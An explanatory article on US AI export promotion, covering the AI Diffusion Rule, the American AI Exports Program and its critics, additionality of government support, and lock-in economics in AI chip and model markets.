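# AI Export Promotion and the "AI Race": The Case for Winning Foreign Markets, and Its Critics

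## Background: economic statecraft, the AI stack and the turn to export promotion

AI export promotion is government help, such as diplomacy, loans, insurance and faster licences, for companies that sell artificial intelligence abroad. Since 2025 the United States has used it as part of its foreign and security policy as well as its trade policy. The policy rests on the claim that the country whose AI the rest of the world uses will be richer and safer than its rivals. *AI Action Plan*, an online summary from the White House, states that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. American officials describe the contest as a race, chiefly against China.

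Few people doubt that selling AI abroad earns money, but it is much less clear that foreign sales make a country safer, that government help increases them, or that they are worth rushing to win.

### Economic statecraft

Governments have long used trade to influence one another. The standard account of the practice is *Economic Statecraft* (1985), by the American political scientist David Baldwin, which defines economic statecraft by its means. An attempt to influence other actors counts if it relies mainly on resources that have something like a market price, whether the goal is military, diplomatic or commercial.

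Baldwin divided the tools of economic statecraft into negative ones, which deny or punish, and positive ones, which offer or reward. Export controls, the legal limits on which goods, software or services may go to which foreign buyers, are negative tools. Britain used them during the Industrial Revolution to restrict exports of textile machinery. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) attributes to opponents of AI controls the view that these restrictions mostly shrank the market for British firms and eventually helped their competitors. One positive tool is lending by the Export-Import Bank, a US federal agency that has financed foreign airlines' purchases of Boeing aircraft. Baldwin's list of positive tools included export subsidies, investment guarantees and the granting of licences, which are close to what Washington now offers sellers of AI.

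An export loan is statecraft in this sense only if the lender also wants to change the buyer's behaviour or reduce a third country's influence over the buyer. A loan meant only to keep an American factory busy is industrial policy. Baldwin also insisted on judging a tool by its costs and by what else the government could have done, as well as by whether the target complied. An AI export programme could therefore do well as trade but badly as statecraft. Economic statecraft is called techno-economic statecraft when the traded resource is technology.

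### The AI stack

The United States wants to export the "AI stack", meaning all the layers that a user of AI needs. Suppose a health ministry wants a service that reads chest X-rays and flags likely tuberculosis. Its doctors see only the application, a screen that shows the image with a score beside it. The application relies on a model, the trained program that turns the image into the score. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run it.

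In the data pipeline and labelling layer, people gather scans from hospitals, convert them to a common format and have radiologists mark which ones show disease, so that the model can be trained or adapted to local patients. Everything runs on hardware made up of storage, networks and servers with AI chips, which the ministry can own or rent from a cloud company. The security layer applies to all the others, and involves keeping patients' records from leaking and stopping intruders from altering or copying the model.

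These are the five layers in Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025. The order lists healthcare as one example of an application. In an October 2025 Federal Register notice, the Commerce Department asked companies whether any layer needed clarifying or expanding.

The ministry can buy different layers from different countries. It could run a Chinese open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, on American chips in a data centre that a local firm owns, under an application by local programmers. The country's AI would then come from several places, and American chip sales would be a poor guide to whose models or standards had spread. The United States has responded to such mixing with the full-stack package, a single offer to a foreign buyer that covers every layer.

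Suppliers also keep different amounts of control after a sale. If relations worsen, chips in a ministry's own building keep working, though spare parts may stop coming, while a foreign cloud company can cut off a rented model the same day. A supplier's leverage, meaning its power to withhold something the buyer needs, is therefore much stronger for services than for hardware already delivered.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States make offers much like the ministry's to Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, with good data centres tied to public applications in health, education or government services. In return, the United States would ask for narrow commitments, including aligning with US export controls and removing Chinese networking hardware from sensitive systems. These conditional offers are positive tools in Baldwin's sense.

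### From chip controls to promotion

American policy on AI exports began with restrictions. In October 2022 the Commerce Department started limiting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, to deny China compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. In 2023 the department added licence requirements for exports to countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, partly out of concern that chips sold there would end up in China, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

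The most ambitious export controls came in the last days of the Biden administration. On January 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The rule covered advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of certain closed models. It sorted all countries into three groups. In *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the tracking service Digital Policy Alert counted 18 close allies that were exempt from the restrictions and about 120 countries that faced caps. Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, remained shut out.

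Most of the detail concerned the middle group, and the Carnegie Endowment gives the figures in units of the H100, a leading chip from the American designer Nvidia:

- A company could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.
- Each country could receive up to 50,000 from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington.
- Large cloud companies that earned trusted status could go beyond the caps. They could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country and no more than 25 percent in the group as a whole, and American ones had to keep most of their advanced chips at home.

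A ceiling of 50,000 chips would have covered much of the commercial use in most countries, though India was likely to reach it quickly. The designers wanted to keep the largest computing clusters, and therefore the most powerful AI systems, in the United States and a few allied countries while allowing ordinary business use elsewhere.

BIS withdrew the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It cited the burden on American companies, the damage to innovation and the insult to dozens of countries that the rule had demoted to "second-tier status". Israel and India had indeed protested at their exclusion from the favoured group.

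The withdrawal was legally weaker because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters at the time that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. The investment writer Gayed (2026) reported in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that formal repeal came only in November 2026.

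Export promotion became official policy on July 23, 2025, when the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan has three parts, covering innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In the third, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration commits to exporting the full AI stack "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The administration argues that failing to meet foreign demand would be an unforced error because it would send buyers to America's rivals.

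Trump signed Executive Order 14320 the same day. It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose full-stack packages, and the government supports the ones it selects with loans, guarantees, insurance and diplomatic help. The order's stated aims include reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

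Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, wrote in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) that the change was a strategic shift from relying mainly on restriction to actively promoting American technology. The emphasis did shift, but export controls remained. The plan that promised exports to willing allies also called for stricter enforcement against chip smuggling and new controls on the parts of chip-making machines.

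Since then, the government has both loosened and tightened export controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China with case-by-case review. The November 2026 rule restored the licence requirements that had preceded the Diffusion Rule. It also added new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-headquartered buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Brazil and Indonesia are two of the five countries where the Carnegie Endowment had wanted the government to concentrate its help.

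### Control, diffusion and leverage

In December 2024, a month before the Diffusion Rule came out, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment sorted the views of companies, academics and officials in the United States, India and the Gulf into three strategies, based on three months of interviews.

Supporters of control want to limit the most advanced AI to a few countries, namely the English-speaking intelligence allies and probably Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. They fear that a government hosting a data centre could steal model weights from it or even seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. They also expect that if more countries reach the frontier, everyone will face more pressure to skimp on safety.

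Supporters of diffusion want American products to reach as many markets as possible quickly. They argue that the first seller has an advantage in cloud computing and AI software, because customers find it hard to switch and a service becomes more valuable as more people use it. They add that if Washington turns a buyer away, the buyer can go to China. Supporters of leverage want to make access to American technology conditional. Some would ask only for AI-related promises, such as secure data centres and incident reports, while others would ask for almost anything, from military basing rights to votes at the United Nations.

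Much of the disagreement between supporters of control and supporters of diffusion depends on how quickly they expect AI to increase national power. If AI is about to produce a sudden jump, even a short lead is worth major sacrifices to protect. If AI resembles electricity, its benefits will arrive over decades and go to the countries that use it most widely, so hoarding it makes little sense. Both forecasts could be right. Frontier models, the most capable available, could improve very fast while hospitals and ministries take years to adopt them. A government in that position would have reason to guard the newest systems and sell older ones freely.

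Leverage takes time to use, and it requires Washington to know how much the buyer values American technology. Microsoft complained repeatedly about the wait for licences for its partnership with G42, an Emirati AI company, and Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Beijing cited the delays as proof that the United States was unreliable. The Diffusion Rule tried to combine all three strategies. The policy that followed it also tries to combine them, in different proportions, by spreading American AI with public money, attaching security conditions and keeping the controls on China.

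GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, made the case for such a combination early in Trump's second term. American strategy then had two parts, strengthening the domestic AI industry and securing its key resources against China. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* proposes adding a third, "strategic promotion", which would make American AI and compute the default in markets that matter for national security and the economy. The government would finance data centres, train foreign users, and sign trade agreements that favour trusted American suppliers and enforce strong security standards. The promotion would be "strategic" in that the government would pick the markets and set conditions, whereas supporters of pure diffusion would leave the choice of customers to the companies.

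### The argument, step by step

Advocates seldom lay out the whole case for promotion in one place. Assembled from their writings, it runs as follows:

1. Government help raises exports: foreign buyers take American AI that they would not otherwise have bought.
2. Exports create lock-in, a state in which switching supplier costs a user more than a better or cheaper rival would save.
3. Lock-in brings the supplier's country income and leverage.
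4. Rivals, above all China, seek the same prize, and a market that one side locks in is largely closed to the other.
5. Therefore speed matters most.

The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* covers most of the ground between the first step and the fourth, from government finance to jobs, growth, security and American AI as "the global default". CNAS (2025) points out that companies like Google and Microsoft earn roughly half their revenue abroad. It also argues that countries that adopt Chinese AI would open themselves to espionage and coercion from Beijing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours "full-stack diffusion", describes a "closing window" in which the United States and its allies still lead in both hardware and software. It warns that Chinese firms could use the revenue and data from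 a captured world market to pull ahead.

Steps 1 to 4 show that arriving early has some value, but they do not establish that speed matters *most*, as step 5 claims. That conclusion also requires assuming that delay does more harm than haste, and haste brings poorer terms, lighter security checks and less time for testing. Lock-in makes the assumption tempting. If the health ministry could change suppliers every year at little expense, an American firm that came second could still win the contract later with a better product, and both the leverage in step 3 and the urgency in step 5 would be small. The argument therefore depends heavily on the second premise, even though it is stated only briefly.

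Steps 3 and 5 are also in tension. A government has leverage when buyers believe it would withhold the goods, and announcing that it must sell before the opportunity passes gives them reason to doubt that.

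## Export promotion: how the US programme works and whether it adds exports

The case for promotion begins with the claim that government help raises exports. Much of the help for AI now runs through the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department launched on October 21, 2025 (International Trade Administration, *Press Releases*). The department then asked companies for comments, and in November it extended the deadline at their request. On March 16, 2026, it invited companies to propose export packages (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). In that announcement, William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said that American leadership in AI depended on exporting it to allies.

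### How a proposal becomes an official package

The call for proposals ran from April 1 to June 30, and the Federal Register (2026) published it on April 10. Commerce wanted bids from "pre-set consortia", standing teams of companies that can together offer a complete AI system. Each team had to show what it could sell and name at least one country or region where it hoped to sell it, but it did not need to have a customer yet.

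Suppose an American cloud company wants to offer the tuberculosis-screening service described earlier to health ministries in Southeast Asia. The company would be the anchor member, which files the proposal and deals with the government for the team. An anchor must have its main place of business in the United States and no foreign parent. It must also affirm that it has sold abroad and can manage delivery in several countries.

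The team has to cover all five layers of the AI stack and include the largest supplier, by value, in each layer. The cloud company might provide the hardware and security itself and recruit a medical-data firm, a model developer and a maker of hospital software.

The nationality rules differ by layer. For hardware, Commerce presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. That may be hard to reach, because factories in Taiwan make many of the chips that American companies design. Falling short does not automatically disqualify a team, though, and a team that reaches 51 percent can still lose.

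For a model to qualify, Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that holds the rights to it. No "country of concern", a statutory category that includes China, may own or control that company, and neither may its citizens or firms. For open-weight models, an American company can also qualify by adapting, securing and supporting someone else's model. A team could use a French open-weight model on those terms but not a Chinese one, because Commerce refuses any package with an open-weight model from a developer in a country of concern.

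Companies from those countries, and companies in which they hold a majority, also cannot serve as members, subcontractors or local installers. Hardware is a partial exception. A team must disclose any equipment from such a company, which implies that a package can contain some.

Commerce can relax the American-ownership rules for foreign companies it calls National Champion Enterprises. In exceptional cases, such a company may be the largest hardware supplier or provide the model in a package for its own country. An Indian developer, for example, could supply the model in a package for India but not in one for Kenya. The team has to explain why the arrangement would advance the US national interest. The exception gives a government that is wary of dependence a domestic company in the deal, but it leaves less of the deal to American suppliers.

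The Secretary of Commerce makes the final decision on each proposal after consulting the Departments of State, War (formerly Defense) and Energy and the White House science office. The officials consider whether the proposal follows the rules and serves the goals of Executive Order 14320, what security risks it carries, and how good its cybersecurity is. They do not use a scoring formula and can weigh these points differently for each proposal. They can approve any number of packages. Commerce aimed to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and to decide within another 60 days.

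### What designation is worth

Once Commerce designates a package, American officials can offer it to foreign governments and companies from a menu. A buyer can take the whole package or only some layers. The team also receives one or more of the following, when officials judge it to be in the US interest:

- introductions to foreign officials and support for particular bids
- a place at the programme's events
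- priority in the review of export licences
- priority referral to federal lenders.

Designation does not guarantee a sale, a licence, a loan or government backing for a bid. A team can ask for a direct loan, an equity investment or political risk insurance, but each agency applies its own legal and credit standards.

Many of these services are older than the programme. The U.S. Department of Commerce says it complements the Commercial Service and the Advocacy Center, which already helped American exporters. In September 2025, a month before the launch, the International Trade Administration announced record foreign contracts for American companies and a Boeing sale to Turkish Airlines. Commerce can also still help companies outside the programme. The programme should therefore be compared with ordinary government help. Designation mainly adds priority in getting that help, and this advantage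 shrinks as Commerce approves more packages.

Priority for licences became more valuable on November 19, 2026, when new licence requirements took effect for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts American-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. An American cloud company could therefore equip its own data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian company building one there would have to wait for a licence. A quick licence decision might persuade the Brazilian company to buy American chips, but the sale would be weak evidence that export promotion works, because the programme would have removed an obstacle created by the department running it.

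### Results by December 2026

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). On November 16, Commerce designated a first group of 33 packages, about 42 percent of the total. Under the department's timetable, complete proposals filed on the last day should have been answered by about September 19, so the announcement came about two months late. Some of the other 45 applications may still be under review.

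IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) explains that 19 companies lead the 33 teams, because several lead more than one. They include Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, the data company Snowflake and the business-software company Salesforce. Salesforce's package runs on its own cloud architecture, manages data with software from Informatica and uses both its own models and other companies' to power AI agents (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Salesforce says that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Such companies are the natural leaders because anchors are required to have foreign experience.

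A second route opened on November 30. It lets companies form an "on-demand" team for a particular foreign deal and supply only the layers it needs. For example, a company selling hospital software to a ministry with its own data centre would no longer need a partner to offer chips.

By then the programme had been renamed the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). On September 29 he signed an order replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, and the White House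 announced it the same day in a *Fact Sheet* (2026).

Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the official reason for the new term, "superintelligence" (SI), was that it better captures the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. The order defines SI as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so the renaming did not change what companies could export. AI developers typically use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, which an export package does not have to contain. The International Trade Administration office that receives proposals also changed its name to the *National SI Center* (2026).

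The November announcements identify no signed export contract won by any of the 33 teams. IANS notes that selection brings access to government support rather than a contract. The closest candidate for a deal under the programme is an AI data centre in South Korea. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, by Winter-Levy and Tawil in Just Security, describes it as the first project marketed as part of the programme. That article was published before the first bids were due, and Commerce designated no packages until November, so designation cannot have produced the project.

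A much larger agreement followed on November 23, one week after the designations. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) states that the department will authorise exports to Qatar of up to 300,000 advanced chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar.

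The total is at least three times the number of H100 equivalents that the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let Qatar receive through 2027, not counting the additional allowance for trusted cloud companies. The comparison is rough because newer chips are more powerful than the H100. Even so, the Qatar agreement allows the sale of far more hardware than any deal publicly linked to the exports programme. Commerce reached the agreement directly with the Qatari government, and its announcement does not mention the programme. The agreement only permits sales, so actual purchases could be lower.

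### Public loans and private capital

The programme's financial help comes mainly from two federal lenders. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) offers loans, guarantees and insurance to support purchases of American goods. The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) invests mostly in developing countries, where it can both lend to projects and buy shares in them. Congress limits EXIM's outstanding commitments to $135 billion. In December 2025 it raised the DFC's limit from $60 billion to $205 billion, so the two together could have up to $340 billion outstanding.

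The two lenders' combined ceilings equal less than seven months of the largest cloud companies' planned capital spending. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, for a total of as much as $595 billion.

Even this comparison overstates the lenders' relative capacity, because their ceilings limit the total they can have outstanding, whereas the companies' figure is for a single year. The same ceilings must also cover aircraft, mines, power stations and everything else the lenders finance. Federal loans can therefore do little to change how much AI infrastructure American companies build worldwide.

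They could still decide whether a particular project goes ahead. Microsoft can raise money without EXIM's help, but a state telecom company in a poor country may struggle to borrow for the ten or fifteen years that a data centre needs. A private lender may also refuse to bear the risk that a future government seizes the building. A modest guarantee could then matter more than a cloud company's entire budget, because the company might never have spent any of it there. The laws governing EXIM and the DFC direct both to supplement private capital rather than compete with it. Commerce's call contains no equally direct rule.

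The State Department has its own initiative, Pax Silica, a partnership with allied countries that began in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, including minerals and chips. The department calls it its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", as Giella reports. In August 2026 the department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Pax Silica is mainly about securing what the United States and its partners need to build AI, while the Commerce programme is mainly about selling the finished systems.

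Pax Silica and Commerce's programme favour different countries. Good supply-chain partners tend to have chip factories, minerals or capital, and many are already close to Washington. South Korea, one of the first countries to join Pax Silica, is an example. A data centre in Seoul may strengthen an alliance without taking a market from China. The case for Commerce's programme is strongest in swing states, which could adopt either American or Chinese AI and have reasons to deal with both countries.

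### Additionality

Additionality is the share of supported exports that would not have happened without the support. Suppose the government supports ten deals worth $1 billion each, and eight would have happened anyway. Officials could truthfully announce $10 billion in supported exports, but the support would have added only $2 billion, so additionality would be 20 percent.

Low additionality also makes support more expensive than it looks. If helping all ten deals cost taxpayers $100 million, the programme would appear to cost one cent per dollar of exports, but each *additional* dollar would cost five cents.

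The true gain could be larger or smaller than $2 billion. If government help brought one of the eight deals forward by a year or doubled its size, part of that deal's value would count as additional. If chips were scarce and the supplier filled the two new orders by making another foreign customer wait, total exports would rise by less than $2 billion, at least for a while. Government support can even lose a sale if it puts off a buyer who fears depending on Washington.

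The programme's value as economic statecraft also depends on which deals are additional. If the two extra deals put American AI into the public health systems of two swing states that would otherwise have bought from China, the programme might be worth its cost even at 20 percent additionality. Two extra data centres in allied countries would bring in the same money but much less influence. Some of the eight other deals could also have security value if officials used their support to obtain stricter protection against chip smuggling than the buyer would otherwise have accepted.

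It is hard to measure how many exports the programme adds because nobody can observe what the teams would have sold without help. Comparing the foreign sales of the 33 designated teams with those of the other applicants could overstate the programme's effect, because Commerce presumably chose teams with stronger proposals, which would have sold more anyway. Commerce has also ruled out a fixed scoring formula, so an evaluator cannot compare teams just above a pass mark with the very similar teams just below it.

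### Choosing deals that need help

Winter-Levy and Tawil warn that most of the deals credited to the programme may be ones that American companies would have closed anyway. They support its strategic aim because they think China is moving fast to make its AI the default in Southeast Asia, Latin America and other contested markets, with state backing that American companies struggle to match. They fear a repeat of 5G, when Chinese equipment became part of mobile networks across the developing world.

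Winter-Levy and Tawil object to how the government chooses what to support. Commerce named no priority countries and left companies to pick their own markets. It did not define the national interest, and it described its four selection factors in fewer than 70 words. They see the South Korean data centre as an early warning, because South Korea is a close ally with a sophisticated technology industry, and American suppliers were already established there.

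The call comes close to testing whether support would add exports. Commerce says a proposal will generally be stronger if the target market has "demonstrated demand" and if American involvement can influence a buyer's choice between American technology and technology from a country of concern. The second criterion would steer support towards contested sales, but the first could steer it away from them, because companies have good reason to enter a market with proven demand on their own. Both criteria are only preferences, and Commerce can approve a package for any foreign market.

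The test is hard to apply on the pre-set route because there is no named buyer. Officials cannot judge whether a particular sale would fail without their help, only whether the government might be useful somewhere in the target market. Winter-Levy and Tawil add that leaving companies to assemble their own teams puts smaller firms at a disadvantage, even though a small firm's specialised product may be what a market needs. Smaller firms are also likely to have fewer contacts in foreign ministries, so an introduction could help them more than it would help Microsoft.

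Defenders of public support can reply that private companies underinvest in contested markets. An American company deciding whether to sell the tuberculosis-screening service in Kenya, for example, will weigh its expected profit against the risk of late payment, a change of government or an unfamiliar regulator. It has no reason to count the benefit to the United States of keeping a Chinese supplier out of the health system. If it succeeds, its American competitors can follow more cheaply because it has shown that the market works. The company may therefore sensibly stay away even when the sale would be worth making for the country.

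Government can close some of that gap. Winter-Levy and Tawil accept that a few deals face obstacles that only the US government can remove. A foreign bank or electricity company may want assurances about security or regulation that a supplier's contract cannot provide, and a foreign government may want to know that an AI project fits into its wider relationship with the United States.

This argument is strong for help in Kenya but weak for help in South Korea, so it justifies the programme only to the extent that officials can tell such cases apart. Defenders could answer that officials do not need to be very accurate, because much of the help is cheap. If an introduction by an ambassador costs almost nothing, making eight unnecessary ones is acceptable if two others lead to new sales. That is convincing for introductions, but less so for loans, which put public money at risk, and for licence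 reviews, where a deal that needed no help can delay one that did.

Winter-Levy and Tawil want Commerce to publish a list of priority markets, made up of large, strategically important countries at risk of becoming locked into Chinese technology. The list would leave out close allies where American companies already operate. It could resemble the Carnegie Endowment's five candidates, which include Brazil and Kenya. The two would also have Commerce explain more fully how it judges the national interest and what evidence it wants.

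The reform would then require each company to identify the specific obstacle blocking its deal and explain how the programme could remove it. Officials can check a claim that no private insurer will cover a data centre against expropriation, but they can do little with a claim that federal support would be helpful. Because companies have an incentive to exaggerate their difficulties, the reform would depend on officials being willing to investigate these claims and sometimes refuse support.

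For a few important deals, Winter-Levy and Tawil would have the US government start the process. Commerce and the US Trade and Development Agency, which helps American companies compete for projects in developing countries, would turn a foreign government's needs into a detailed request. American companies would compete to meet it, and federal lenders would support whichever eligible bid the foreign government chose. Winter-Levy and Tawil would use this approach sparingly because officials can misread what a buyer wants or push companies into projects with poor prospects.

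The on-demand route that opened in November meets part of the criticism. An applicant now brings a particular deal, so officials can ask what stands in its way. But the deals that are easiest to document, with a willing buyer and a sound business plan, are also the most likely to close without help. Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge that the deals that most need government support are the most likely to become white elephants, with no sustainable business behind them. If Commerce judges the programme by the number of contracts signed, its staff will have good reason to prefer the safe deals, and supported exports could grow while additionality falls.

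## Lock-in: the economic case for winning AI markets abroad

The economic case for hurrying to win AI markets abroad depends on the claim that a sale today, beyond its one-time revenue, makes later sales easier and strengthens the seller's whole industry. Advocates name four gains: export income, money for research, a larger base of developers and influence over technical standards. Each arises differently, and some disappear as soon as the customer leaves, though advocates often present them as a single benefit.

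### Four gains from selling abroad

The most obvious gain from winning foreign markets is income. According to the America First Policy Institute, American buyers accounted for 19.2 percent of world demand for semiconductors in 2024, while American companies held 50.4 percent of the market and made about three-quarters of their sales abroad. The industry could not sustain its size on domestic sales alone. The institute also cites research in which each dollar of EXIM support raised American exports by $4.50, although that result is not specific to AI.

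The link between exports and American jobs is less direct. The institute expects exports to employ more Americans in chipmaking, engineering, construction and energy, but its evidence comes mainly from the building boom at home. An American company that builds a data centre in Nairobi will probably hire Kenyan builders. Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and the institute finds this dependence troubling. Much of the American gain therefore goes to chip designers, software engineers and shareholders.

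Foreign sales also pay for research. Designing a chip or training a model costs about the same whether one country buys it or fifty do, so each extra customer helps fund the next generation. *America's AI Export Strategy* (Botting, 2025) applies this reasoning to the revenue and data that Chinese companies gain from contracts abroad, and therefore argues for letting federal lenders take risks that a commercial bank would refuse. The argument is weaker when chips are scarce, because a supplier that already sells everything it can make gains no scale by selling abroad instead of at home.

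Selling chips abroad brings in developers because customers write software for the chips they buy. Programmers who use Nvidia's chips usually rely on CUDA, the company's own software, either directly or through open-source libraries such as PyTorch. When a programmer in Jakarta publishes a faster routine for CUDA, every other Nvidia customer can use it, which makes the hardware more useful at no cost to Nvidia.

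The institute's example for standards is the mobile phone, where the European standard, GSM, competed with an American one, CDMA, around 2000. The institute regards CDMA as the better technology, but more companies adopted GSM, which had over 90 percent of the market by 2014. The institute wants CUDA and other American AI standards to win in the same way. GSM's victory was incomplete, however, because the GSM family adopted a form of CDMA radio for its third generation.

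Matthew Rose of Snowflake goes further in the Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* (2026). Rose argues that a country that builds its hospitals or power grid on American AI also adopts American standards for privacy and security, and can hardly reverse the choice later. Snowflake leads one of the designated export teams, so it has money at stake. Telling foreign customers that the choice is so hard to reverse could also put them off.

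Income and research money stop when the customer stops buying, but a base of developers or a common standard can outlast any one contract. Either one gives people who have never dealt with the supplier a reason to buy from it.

### Increasing returns and the cost of switching

Economists say that a technology has increasing returns to adoption when it improves as more people use it. Hydroelectric dams, by contrast, become more expensive as they spread, because engineers build on the best sites first. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) gave the classic account of how technologies with increasing returns compete. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) had introduced the idea with an island where cars arrive all at once and no law sets which side of the road to drive on. Once enough drivers happen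 to choose one side, everyone else joins them, whether or not it is the better side.

In Arthur's model, each buyer must choose between two new technologies, A and B, and then keeps the choice. Half of the buyers lean towards A and half towards B, and they arrive in random order. A buyer who leans towards A gets:

- from A: *a* + *r* × (number of earlier A buyers)
- from B: *b* + *r* × (number of earlier B buyers)

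Here *a* is larger than *b*, and *r* is the value that each earlier buyer adds. This buyer chooses B over A once B's lead in earlier buyers exceeds (*a* − *b*) / *r*.

Suppose buyers choose between American and Chinese chips. A buyer who leans American values the American chips at $5 million more over a five-year contract, and a buyer who leans Chinese has the opposite preference. Each earlier user of a chip adds $0.1 million to its value, through extra tools and trained engineers. The tipping point is then a lead of 5 / 0.1, or 50 users. While neither side leads by more than 50, buyers follow their own preferences, and the lead rises and falls depending on who buys next. If the American lead passes 50, even buyers who lean Chinese do better with American chips, so every later buyer chooses them and the lead keeps growing.

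Arthur drew several conclusions that matter for export policy. The better technology can lose. Small early events decide the winner, so even an observer who knows every buyer's preferences cannot predict it. Once the market has tipped, a modest tax or subsidy no longer changes the result.

Advocates want to act early because, with the same numbers, waiting raises the cost sharply. Suppose the two sides are level and the next 50 buyers all lean Chinese. Washington must offer the first one a $5 million discount to choose American chips. That sale gives the American side a lead of one, so the next buyer needs only $4.9 million, and the fiftieth needs $0.1 million. The total is $127.5 million. If Washington waits until the Chinese side leads by 100, it is three times as far from the tipping point and must win over 150 such buyers, starting with a $15 million discount for the first. The total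 is then about $1.13 billion, almost nine times as much.

Arthur kept the model simple by assuming that nobody owns or prices the technologies and that buyers never switch. Neither assumption fits AI. Nvidia owns CUDA and sets its own prices, Beijing can subsidise Chinese suppliers, and a health ministry can look for a new supplier when its contract ends. A more realistic buyer would compare offers like this:

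value = quality + benefit from other users − price − cost of switching

Suppose a customer already uses an American supplier with 200 other users. A Chinese rival has 100 users and slightly lower quality but charges a third less. The invented figures below are in millions of dollars over five years.

| | Chips: stay | Chips: switch | Model: stay | Model: switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 100 | 95 | 100 | 95 |
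| Benefit from other users | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Price | −60 | −40 | −60 | −40 |
| Cost of switching | 0 | −30 | 0 | −2 |
| **Net value** | **60** | **35** | **42** | **54** |

Changing chips requires the customer's engineers to rewrite and retest software, while changing models may only require them to send the same requests to a different company's interface and check the answers. Customers also benefit less from other users of the same model than from other users of the same chip. A hospital in Nairobi, for example, gains little when a bank in Lima chooses the same model.

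On quality and price alone, the Chinese offer is better by $15 million in both cases. The chip customer still stays with the American supplier, and the Chinese supplier would have to cut its price by another $25 million to win the contract. The model customer switches to the Chinese supplier and is $12 million better off. A new chip buyer, with no old software to rewrite, would get $65 million in value from the Chinese supplier and $60 million from the American one. So the American company would keep its existing chip customers but lose new ones, and each loss would reduce its lead in users.

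Models can also become hard to replace. A ministry that has adapted a model to its patients' X-rays and tested it with local doctors would have to repeat much of that work to switch to another. In the table, the ministry would keep its current model if switching cost more than $14 million. A full-stack package can raise that cost further by tying the model to the supplier's data systems and applications.

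Switching also takes up a smaller share of a large buyer's budget, because rewriting software costs roughly the same for a thousand chips as for a million. The $30 million in the table would be half of a $60 million chip budget but less than 1 percent of a $5 billion one. In an April 2026 interview with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the American developer Anthropic already runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang replied that such changes take a lot of work and that the models do not run better on other chips. Both points can be true, since a leading laboratory can afford work that a small software firm cannot.

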